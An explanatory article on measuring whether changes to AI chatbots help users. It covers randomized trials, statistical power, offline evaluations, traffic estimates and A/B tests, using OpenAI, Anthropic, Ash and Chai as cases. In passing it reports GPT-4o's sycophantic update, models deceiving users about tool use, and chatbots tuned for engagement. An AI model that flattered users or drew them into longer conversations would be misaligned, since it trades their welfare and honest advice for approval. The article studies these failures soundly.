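# Randomized trials as evidence that a change in an AI model's behavior helps its users

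## What it means to show that a change in a model helps users

In a randomized trial of AI behavior, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a model and compare how they fare. Companies and academics use these trials, alongside several cheaper methods, to find out whether a change to a chatbot is good for the people who talk to it. The question keeps coming up because developers continue to change models long after release. Some changes concern speed or accuracy, while others concern users' welfare, such as making a model less flattering or more careful with someone in distress. When a developer announces that such a change has made users better off, its evidence may show only how the model's text changed, not how users' lives did.

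### How developers change a deployed model

The most thorough way to change a model's behavior is to train it further. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt and the company rates them with several reward signals (whether they are correct, safe, and liked by users). Training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely, so a different mix of signals produces a different model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

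Developers can act much more quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions they put in front of every conversation. After an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic (inclined to affirm or flatter users without good reason), OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

A developer can also leave each model as it is and change which one answers. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this routing is temporary and happens message by message (statement reposted by Simon Willison, 2025). So a user who nominally has the new behavior may see it in only a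 few replies.

Finally, product features are separate from the model itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) announced reminders to take breaks in long sessions and wider access to crisis hotlines, along with retraining and rerouting. If users' lives had improved afterwards, nobody could have told which of the four changes was responsible.

### From response to reaction to outcome

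Suppose a developer retrains a model to suggest contacting a friend when a user seems lonely. (The example is invented, though OpenAI does train its models to "encourage real-world connection" when a user shows signs of emotional reliance.) The developer hopes that the model will make the suggestion, the user will act on it, and some weeks later the user will be less lonely.

Changing a model so that it suggests lonely users phone someone can fail to help them at several steps. The model may make the suggestion whenever a test prompt contains the words "I am lonely" but miss a real user who writes only that the weekend was long. If the model does make the suggestion, the user may ignore it, or take it as a brush-off and move to another chatbot. Some users will give the reply a thumbs-up but not phone anyone.

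Even a user who does phone a friend may end up no less lonely, because the friend is busy, the call goes badly, or the loneliness has little to do with how often the user talks to friends. This last kind of failure is easy to underrate because every visible step before it has worked. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health* describes an example from a trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retail chain, which offered a wellness program at some worksites and not at others. After 18 months, the share of employees who reported exercising regularly was about 8 percentage points higher at the worksites with the program, and the share actively managing their weight was about 14 points higher. But employees at those worksites were no healthier than employees at the others, and their medical spending was no lower.

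A change that helps users can reduce how much they use the model. For example, a lonely user who starts seeing friends again will probably chat less with the model. A team that treats time in the app as a sign of satisfaction would then see the change as a failure.

It helps, then, to keep three claims apart:

1. *Responses changed.* The model now suggests contacting a friend more often than it did. Offline evaluation bears directly on this claim: the developer runs a fixed set of prompts or conversations through both versions and scores the replies, with no live user affected. So does scoring a sample of production traffic, the conversations that real users have with the deployed model.
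2. *Users reacted differently.* They rated the replies higher, say, or came back less often. Direct evidence is a record of what users do in and around the product, and it usually comes from an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions on live users.
3. *Users are better off.* This claim concerns a user outcome, a state of the person outside the conversation, such as loneliness or depressive symptoms. Direct evidence has to come from the people themselves or from records about them. The design that supplies it most cleanly is the randomized controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people to conditions by chance and compares outcomes that the researchers named in advance.

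Evidence for an earlier claim can support a later one only if there is also an argument linking the two. OpenAI acknowledges this gap when it calls its offline evaluations "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Every improvement the company reported in October 2025, including the headline 65 to 80% reduction in undesired responses, is direct evidence only for the first claim.

### What "helps" means as a comparison

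Let *Y* be a user outcome, for instance a person's score on a loneliness questionnaire after four weeks. Each person has two possible values of it: *Y*(new), the score after four weeks with the new model, and *Y*(old), the score after the same four weeks with the old one. The causal effect of the change on that person is *Y*(new) − *Y*(old). Nobody can ever observe it, since the person lives through those weeks once. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistical way around it is to give up on the individual and estimate the average over a population:

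$$\text{average causal effect} = E[Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{old})] = E[Y(\text{new})] - E[Y(\text{old})]$$

Both averages on the right run over the same people. The formula also has two conditions, and Holland insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative, which researchers call the comparator. The claim "The new model reduces loneliness" is therefore incomplete without a comparator. The new model may reduce loneliness compared with the old model and increase it compared with having no chatbot.

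A change can help some users and harm others even if its average effect is zero. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine 20 Greek gods and heroes and list whether each would die with a heart transplant and without one. The transplant kills six who would have lived, saves six who would have died and makes no difference to the other eight, so its average effect is zero. Similarly, a nudge toward friends could help users who have someone to call and hurt those who are reminded that they have no one.

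A developer can't reliably estimate the average by measuring the same users before and after the change, because other things in their lives change too. In the student trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over the semester both among students who received the AI intervention and among those who did not, but it fell faster among those who received it. Only that extra decline can be attributed to the intervention. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole decline to it.

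Comparing people who chose the new model with people who kept the old one is no safer. Users who opt for a model that talks about friends may well be the ones who have friends. If, for simplicity, the change has the same effect on everyone, Holland's algebra splits the observed gap into two parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect} + \{E[Y(\text{old}) \mid \text{chose new}] - E[Y(\text{old}) \mid \text{chose old}]\}$$

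The term in braces is the difference that would have existed between the two groups if everyone had kept the old model. Suppose those who switched would have averaged 40 points on the loneliness scale with the old model, and those who stayed would have averaged 46. A new model that has no effect will then appear to cut loneliness by 6 points.

This bias can be large. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) offered a wellness program to a random subset of University of Illinois employees who had joined their study, so they could analyze the same program as both an observational study and a randomized trial. Among employees with the offer, those who took part spent $137 a month less on medical care than those who did not, and went to the campus gym on 3.5 more days a year. When the researchers used the random offer to estimate the effect of taking part,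 they found $18 a month more in medical spending and 0.1 fewer gym days a year, neither distinguishable from zero. Adjusting the observational comparison for many known characteristics only reduced the misleading saving to $104 a month. Controlling for age and past usage in an observational study of chatbot users may also leave much of the bias in place.

Random assignment removes the bias because a coin flip is unrelated to how lonely someone is, how many friends they have, or any other characteristic, including those nobody thought to measure. The term in braces is therefore zero on average, and the difference between the groups, which researchers call arms, estimates the average causal effect. This requires comparing everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other. Comparing only the users who followed the model's suggestion with everyone in the other arm reintroduces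 the bias, because those users chose to follow it.

The randomization also has to work. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that a caching fault at the news site Upworthy had probably stopped headlines from reaching readers at random. The fault may have affected 7,004 of the site's archived A/B tests, or 22%.

### How big an effect, and how many people

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 625 American ChatGPT users. One group gave up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other for one day. The researchers preferred one day to no abstention at all because it made the two groups' experiences more alike, which reduced the chance that participants would answer to please the researchers or that more people would drop out of one group than the other.

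Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the fourteen-day arm. This is a standardized effect, meaning the difference between arms divided by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. If scores on a questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.10 SD is one point. Standardizing lets researchers compare trials that use different questionnaires, but they can't tell from a standardized effect whether a person would notice a one-point difference.

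A different 625 people would have given a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers ran many such trials and computed an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The p-value that Zhao and colleagues reported for loneliness, 0.028, corresponds to an interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 standard deviations, so the true effect could be nearly double the estimate or close to zero. They found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. The trial also tested going without AI for two weeks, which is a far bigger intervention than a change in how a model replies. If that moves loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation, adding a line of advice to some conversations will probably move it by less.

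Small effects need many people. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers commonly aim for 80% while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For those two settings, Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, recommended memorizing one formula. In SD units it reads

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

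where *n* is the number of people in each arm and *d* the standardized effect. The 16 is easy to reconstruct, and Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* has the full derivation. With *n* people per arm, the standard error of the difference between arms (its typical chance variation) is √(2/*n*) SD. A result counts as significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to clear that bar, the true effect has to sit a further 0.84 standard errors out. So *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to *n* = 15.7/*d*², and Lehr rounded up.

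Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, which researchers conventionally call small, requires 16/0.04 = 400 people per arm. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD requires 16/0.0025 = 6,400 per arm, or 12,800 in all, because the required sample quadruples each time the effect halves. A developer that finds "no significant difference" with 400 people per arm has therefore learned little about whether the change has a benefit or harm of 0.05 SD, which may still matter across a very large user base.

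By Lehr's formula, which assumes a single measurement per person, a trial with about 310 people per arm can reliably detect only effects of 0.23 SD or more. Better designs can detect smaller effects with the same number of people. Zhao and colleagues could do so because they surveyed each participant before the abstention and four times during the study period, and analyzed the changes, which removes much of the lasting difference between people.

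### An A/B test is a randomized trial too

A/B tests are randomized experiments, so everything above about coin flips applies to them. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include medical researchers and experimenters from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, states that all such tests are randomized. They are also very large. With a million users in each arm, Lehr's formula puts the smallest reliably detectable effect at 0.004 SD, far smaller than almost any clinical trial could detect. A/B tests differ from clinical-style RCTs in their customs about what to measure, for how long and how publicly.

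The outcomes differ most. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses side by side, and usage patterns, all of which are reactions. In a clinical-style trial of the invented change, researchers would ask participants how lonely they are. They would also follow them for longer. Kohavi and colleagues say final A/B results are usually based on one to two weeks of data, and they call the time horizon a major difference from medicine. Zhao and colleagues followed their participants for five weeks, which is still short for a change in someone's social life.

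People in a clinical-style trial know that they are in one and have agreed to it, which respects them but also narrows who takes part. Zhao and colleagues could enroll only people willing to abstain from AI for $40 a week, and heavy users who would refuse that offer may be the ones of most interest. A/B tests avoid this problem by including users without asking them to opt in. Companies build these tests so smoothly into their products that most people do not notice them, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*.

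Researchers can also register a trial in advance, filing their hypotheses and main outcomes before they see results, as Zhao and colleagues did for loneliness. Without this step, an experimenter who tracks enough measures can expect to find an apparent effect by chance. Kohavi and colleagues describe platforms that compute over 1,000 metrics for each experiment. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 would show a "significant" difference even if the change did nothing. Well-run companies guard against this by choosing one or a few metrics to decide the result and by rerunning surprising experiments. Outsiders cannot check that they did, because most findings stay in internal presentations and documents.

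The method doesn't require any of these customs. A developer could run an A/B test that is also a randomized controlled trial. It could register loneliness as the outcome beforehand, keep two versions of a model running for three months, invite a random sample of users from both arms to answer a loneliness questionnaire, and publish the results whatever they were.

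## Scoring the model's responses: offline tests and traffic monitoring

A developer can show that a model's responses changed by running an offline evaluation or scoring production traffic. Both methods require deciding what a good reply looks like and then counting how often the model gives one. OpenAI used both for its October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model and got quite different figures.

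### How to build an offline evaluation

A developer starts by writing down which replies it wants and which it doesn't. OpenAI calls these guides taxonomies, and outside mental health experts review them. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. For delusions, a reply that went along with the belief would fail, even if it was sympathetic. In a sample reply OpenAI published, to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model acknowledges the fear, tells the user that no aircraft can do this, offers a grounding exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a friend.

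Next, the developer collects prompts. Most conversations in a random sample would be ordinary ones that both versions handle well, so OpenAI picks conversations that are likely to go wrong. It had more than 1,000 for each of three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which supplements the safety report published with that model, the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally.

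The developer then runs every prompt through each version and grades the replies. Clinicians can do the grading, but they are slow and expensive. For large tests, OpenAI uses another language model to read each conversation and judge whether the reply passes. The compliance rate is the share of replies that pass.

A reply can pass an offline test without being useful to the person who gets it. OpenAI's announcement describes the October model as 92% compliant with desired behavior on severe symptoms, but in the system card, what appears to be the same score (0.926) is the share of replies that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow.

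The result of a comparison can also depend on how failure is defined. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, against three versions of GPT-5. (Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.) Because a model's answers vary, they put each of 30 questions about suicide to each model 100 times, and a language model judged whether each reply answered the question directly. Ash answered directly 11% of the time and the original GPT-5 54%. The paper's abstract presents these as rates of "enabling or harmful content". But clinicians had rated the questions from very low to very high risk, and GPT-5 never directly answered any of the six most dangerous ones. It always answered the very-low-risk ones, where the user presumably needs a direct answer. GPT-5 did look worse in the second-highest risk category,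 where it answered directly a third of the time and Ash never did. Still, much of the overall gap comes from questions that a good assistant could reasonably answer.

OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its behavior, and clinicians wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts as part of the same work. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model learned the taxonomies, but no evidence that they are right. A developer can at least avoid training on the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company waited until training had finished to build several tests of whether the model respects restrictions.

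### One update, three measures

For the October update, OpenAI reported an automated test, a review by clinicians and an estimate from production traffic. The automated scores are compliance rates, while the other two measures are falls in the rate of bad replies. To compare them, let *c* be the compliance rate, so that 1 − *c* is the failure rate. Then

$$\text{fall in failures} = 1 - \frac{1 - c_{\text{new}}}{1 - c_{\text{old}}}$$

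For severe symptoms, compliance rose from 27 to 92%, so failures went from 73 to 8%, a fall of 89%.

| Area | Automated compliance, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 | Fall in failures this implies | Clinicians' ratings: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Estimated fall in undesired responses in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% (677 responses) | 65% |
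| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% (630 responses) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% (507 responses) | about 80% |

On severe symptoms, the update removed 89%, 39% or 65% of the failures, depending on the measure. The figures differ partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two measures compared it with the August 15 version of GPT-5. If the August version handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o did, the new model could more easily beat it by a wide margin.

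The choice of prompts also affects the scores. If two models each mishandle 10% of all prompts, but not the same ones, then on a test built entirely from the old model's failures, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's selection was surely less extreme, but it also favors the new model. On two other self-harm tests of the same two versions in the system card, scores rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890. Those are 47% and 44% fewer failures, compared with 61% in the table.

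Finally, clinicians who scored the same responses agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some of that disagreement is probably about what good care is, which no grading procedure can remove. But any that comes from random error will shrink the measured improvement. For example, two clinicians who each misjudge 15% of responses at random will agree about 74% of the time. If undesired responses really fall from 50 to 10%, a reduction of 80%, these clinicians will report a fall from 50 to 22%, a reduction of 56%. Such errors could explain some of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the automated ones, though a language model may grade consistently because it makes the same mistake every time.

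Because the baseline, prompts and graders all changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. All three measures showed large improvements in the responses in every area. None of them included a user outcome, so they can't show whether the better responses improved users' lives.

### Comparing traffic before and after

Of the three estimates, the one from production traffic is closest to what users saw, and it is the one OpenAI put in its headline. To make such an estimate, a developer samples conversations from the weeks before a release, uses a detector to find those that involve, say, suicidal thoughts, and grades the model's replies. The developer then does the same for the weeks after the release and compares the two failure rates.

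But the model may not be the only thing that changed. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time when users state suicidal thoughts openly and 40% of the time when they only hint at them. If open statements rise from 50% to 80% of these conversations, the failure rate will drop from 25% to 16% with the same model. The period from mid-August to October includes the start of the school year in many countries, so who was writing to ChatGPT, and about what, probably changed somewhat.

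The new model can also change which conversations are in the sample. If it gives out a hotline number at the first sign of distress, some users will stop bringing up suicide. The detector will then find fewer and shorter conversations about it, and the difficult late stages of long ones may disappear from the data. A developer could mistake these changes for evidence that the model handles such conversations better.

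The hotline and rerouting changes that OpenAI made in the same period may also have affected the traffic estimates. OpenAI credits the 65% reduction for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model." It published the estimates without confidence intervals and warned that they could change materially as its taxonomies, measurement methods and users' behavior changed.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have since measured how much failure rates drift. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked how often models misbehaved in 20 ways, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model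 to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. The largest differences, however, tended to come with a new model. A 65% reduction is nearly a threefold change, so ordinary drift probably doesn't explain all of it.

An A/B test, with one fixed detector applied to both groups, would deal with most of these problems.

### Finding rare conversations

A developer has to find sensitive conversations before grading them. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages indicate possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The corresponding shares of users in a given week were 0.07%, 0.15% and 0.15%. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so 0.15% would be about 1.35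 million people.

Detecting something this rare is hard even with a very accurate detector. Sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of relevant messages that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of irrelevant messages that it correctly leaves alone. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and run it on a million messages of which 100 (0.01%) are relevant. It will catch 90 of the 100. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 messages. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore

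$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

Counting every flag as correct would give a prevalence of 0.11%, eleven times the true figure. A developer can correct for false alarms only if it knows their rate with great precision. If the true specificity were 99.89% instead of 99.9%, there would be another 100 false alarms per million messages, as many as there are relevant messages.

Small changes to the detector can then look like changes to the model. Suppose the model replies badly to 20% of the relevant messages and well to all the false alarms. The developer will find 18 bad replies among 1,090 flagged messages, or 1.7%. If engineers improve the detector's specificity to 99.95%, false alarms will fall to 500, and the same 18 bad replies will make up 3.1% of flagged messages. The rate will have almost doubled without any change in the model. A before-and-after comparison is only reliable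 if the developer runs the same detector on messages from both periods.

OpenAI says it tolerates some false positives so as not to miss too many real cases. A second check can reduce the false positives. Ash, for example, uses a fast detector tuned to miss little, then a slower language model that confirms or rejects each flag. In the worked example, a second check that confirms 90% of the flagged real cases and rejects 99% of the false alarms would leave 81 real cases and 10 false alarms, for a precision of 89%. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is optimistic when both read the same ambiguous message.

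### Whether test scores carry over to real conversations

OpenAI picks its test prompts for difficulty, so it says that failure rates on them do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues checked whether such prompts can still predict if a new model will do better or worse in real use. They studied GPT-5 reasoning models, using the same kind of hard-prompt test that OpenAI reports in its system cards. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between deployments. The hard prompts predicted the right direction in 7 of them, about as often as guessing would. With only 13 cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 25 to 81%, so the result doesn't show that the tests are worthless, but it does mean that a developer can't assume a model that does better on them will also do better in real use.

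The researchers had a better method, called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count the bad replies. This predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases. Because the conversations are ordinary, the method also estimates how often users will see each kind of failure, which a set of hard prompts can't do directly.

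The estimated rates are rough, typically within a factor of two to five of what later happened. In the worst case, the researchers underestimated the rate of one type of misbehavior 21-fold. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that no rates would change, mainly because many hardly changed. The method also stops after one reply, so a developer can't see how a user would have responded to it. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a replay of one million.

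Stamatis and colleagues studied the same question by auditing 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A language model searched them for signs of suicide risk or self-injury, and clinical psychologists reviewed the conversations it flagged that Ash's own detector had missed. They found three cases of self-injury in which the user received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. The three cases were 0.38% of the flagged conversations, compared with failure rates of up to 11% on the published tests.

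This comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested Ash's language model alone, while real users also had the detector, which displays a banner with crisis resources. Psychologists also never read conversations that both the detector and the searching model missed, so the researchers call their figure a lower bound. The test prompts probably overstate how often Ash fails its users, but it is unclear by how much.

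Even an ordinary question can get a different answer in a test than in real use. Developers usually send test prompts to a model that knows nothing about the person asking, whereas chat products may draw on stored memories or past searches. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users each paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same underlying models without any user history.

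On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, answers varied more in real users' accounts than in models without history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, users received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the offline test.

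The study is limited as evidence about vulnerable users because none of its prompts concerned distress, and Wang and colleagues deliberately chose knowledge and ethics questions that the models already answered inconsistently. Chat products also differ from bare models in their system prompts, so personalization may not account for the whole gap. But the finding is still a problem for any test of how a model treats someone who is lonely or delusional, because such a user may have months of relevant history with the model.

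The researchers also tried simulating that history by giving the model an invented user profile or someone else's past conversations. The invented profiles produced even more varied recommendations than the real accounts did. Simulating history looks like a promising way to make offline tests more realistic, if developers check the simulated users against real ones.

### Testing long conversations and memory

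Newer evaluations try to cover risks that a single message doesn't reveal. For example, a question about medication doses may be harmless from most people but alarming from someone who talked about suicide the day before. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the May updates improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that ran across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates. A 50% gain could mean that safe responses rose from 60 to 90%, which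 would eliminate three-quarters of the failures, or from 40 to 60%, which would eliminate only a third and leave the model failing in two cases out of five.

OpenAI also graded the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. It found no meaningful user preference between ordinary chats with the summaries and ordinary chats without them. This is some reassurance that the feature doesn't spoil everyday use, but preference only shows how users reacted, and the summaries are meant to protect people whose chats are not ordinary.

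OpenAI also began testing with simulated users, who react to what the model writes and push it toward a bad reply over many turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in the mental health simulations, the share of acceptable messages rose from 82.0% with GPT-5.5 to 99.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell by 95%. Using replayed ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI predicted that disallowed mental health responses would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of turns, or by roughly 40%. As with the October 2025 update, the improvement looks much smaller in everyday conversations than in hard ones.

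These scores count messages rather than conversations, which makes the model look somewhat better. If 99.1% of messages are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 17% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the chance lower. Readers also can't use scores from different system cards to track a long-term trend. OpenAI cautions against comparing them because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing.

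Later models did not all clearly improve on their predecessors. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulated-user tests and in all six of its tests for users under 18, which include emotional reliance. Anthropic reports on "user wellbeing" with each major release of its Claude models. In July 2026 it judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to its predecessor, though the new model's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. In September Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results against Mythos 5 in safety tests that also covered well-being. Anthropic has also published evaluations of sycophancy, which require a grader to judge the truth of a reply as well as its tone.

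### What offline tests are good for

Offline tests are the right tool for some purposes. A developer can finish one before release, while still free to change the model. It can send both versions the same prompts, so a difference in scores can't come from a difference in users. It can also repeat every prompt a hundred times. If the prompts are public, outsiders can do so too, as Stamatis and colleagues did with four published test sets.

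Offline tests also allow a developer to study dangerous situations in large numbers. To confirm in live traffic that disallowed mental health responses had fallen from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns, a developer would need to grade about 400,000 turns from each version, by Lehr's formula. In an offline test, a thousand hard prompts are more than enough to distinguish a model that fails 73% of them from one that fails 8%. Offline tests can also reveal that a new version encourages a delusion or explains how to tie a noose without exposing anyone in distress to the reply, whereas an experiment on live users finds a harmful reply only after someone has received it.

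This makes offline tests especially useful for catching changes that make responses worse. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. The company says it largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. It didn't need a trial to justify that decision, because a bad reply to a suicidal user should be fixed even before anyone has measured the harm.

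Sometimes an offline test shows a problem that doesn't appear in live use. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for that August's updates, reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's messages were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it was replacing. The failure rate tripled, and the difference was statistically significant. But when OpenAI tried the new model in online experiments, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company released the model and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

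## A/B tests on live users

Online experiments like the ones OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol are usually A/B tests. Unlike offline tests, they can show whether real users react differently to a new model. But a model can do well in an A/B test and still be bad for its users, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### How a developer runs an A/B test

The developer takes a small share of its accounts and splits them at random between the old model and the new one. Software usually does this by turning each account's ID into a random-looking number, so that the account always stays in the same arm. If the developer randomized individual messages instead, most users would get replies from both models, and nobody could tell whether they came back the next day because of the old model or the new one.

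Testing on a small share of users limits the damage if the new model turns out to be bad, and a large company still gets plenty of data. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the April update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A test on 0.1% of them would have included 500,000 people.

Before the test starts, the developer should choose a primary metric, which the new model has to improve, and some guardrail metrics, which must not get worse. A launch rule combines them. For example, the developer might launch the new model if more users come back the next day and neither thumbs-down ratings nor harmful replies increase.

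"Does not increase" often means "shows no statistically significant increase", which is a weak safeguard against rare problems. Suppose the old model gives a harmful reply in 2 of every 10,000 turns, and graders check 100,000 turns from each arm. They should find about 20 harmful replies from the old model, and about 30 from the new one if it gives them 50% more often. The difference of 10 has a standard error of about 7, so the test will miss the problem roughly 70% of the time. A safer rule is to launch only if the confidence interval excludes any increase the developer would consider unacceptable.

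### What the usual metrics leave out

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a user felt about a reply just after reading it. For example, someone who asks whether to quit a job will rate the advice long before finding out if it was good. Users who click are also not typical of all users. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that users mostly click thumbs-down in frustration, and suspects that thumbs-up clicks reward replies that bait people into continuing the conversation.

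Side-by-side preferences detect small differences better because the user compares two replies to the same message. But the user also wrote that message, and may prefer the reply that agrees with them. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks this arrangement probably produces sycophancy.

Usage can rise because a model is more useful, because it takes more messages to get an answer, or because people are asking it things they used to ask each other. The last is plausible even for people who use a chatbot mainly for work. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent use of ChatGPT. Those who gave up AI for two weeks did not report working significantly more or less, but they reported more in-person interactions than the other arm, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise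 have asked AI.

High usage isn't a good measure of harm, either. How abstaining from AI affected participants' loneliness was unrelated to how much time they had been spending with it each day.

Return visits are stronger evidence than thumbs ratings, since people do stop using tools that don't help them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defends the metric on these grounds. But people also return to a model because they are attached to it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested that its replacement was cold, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still choosing GPT-4o every day. Their loyalty shows that they valued the model, but not whether it was good for them. Platformer described a study in which people rated chatbot replies more highly when the chatbot endorsed their behavior, and said they were more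 likely to come back to it for advice. Measured by thumbs ratings or return visits, that endorsement would have looked like an improvement.

Some developers have deliberately optimized for these metrics. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots designed as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a second model to predict from past conversations how users would react to a reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. This increased average conversation length by up to 70% compared with the same chatbot without the selection step.

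In a thirty-day A/B test, the researchers compared three versions of the scoring model, each trained to predict a different reaction:

| Reaction the scoring model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

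One version increased conversation length much more than the other but increased retention only half as much, so even a company that cares only about engagement could choose a different version depending on its metric. Irvine and colleagues did not measure any user outcome. They argued that a social chatbot's purpose is to be engaging and entertaining, which is a reasonable standard for a chatbot playing a fictional pirate but less so for one acting as a friend or mentor.

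They also found that an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. This is a problem for tests of safety changes that make a model slower, such as sending distressed users to a reasoning model. If those users write less, the developer can't tell whether they disliked the new replies or just the wait.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial by itself, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, so training directly favored replies that users were likely to approve of. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

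The resulting model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the favorable results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the model.

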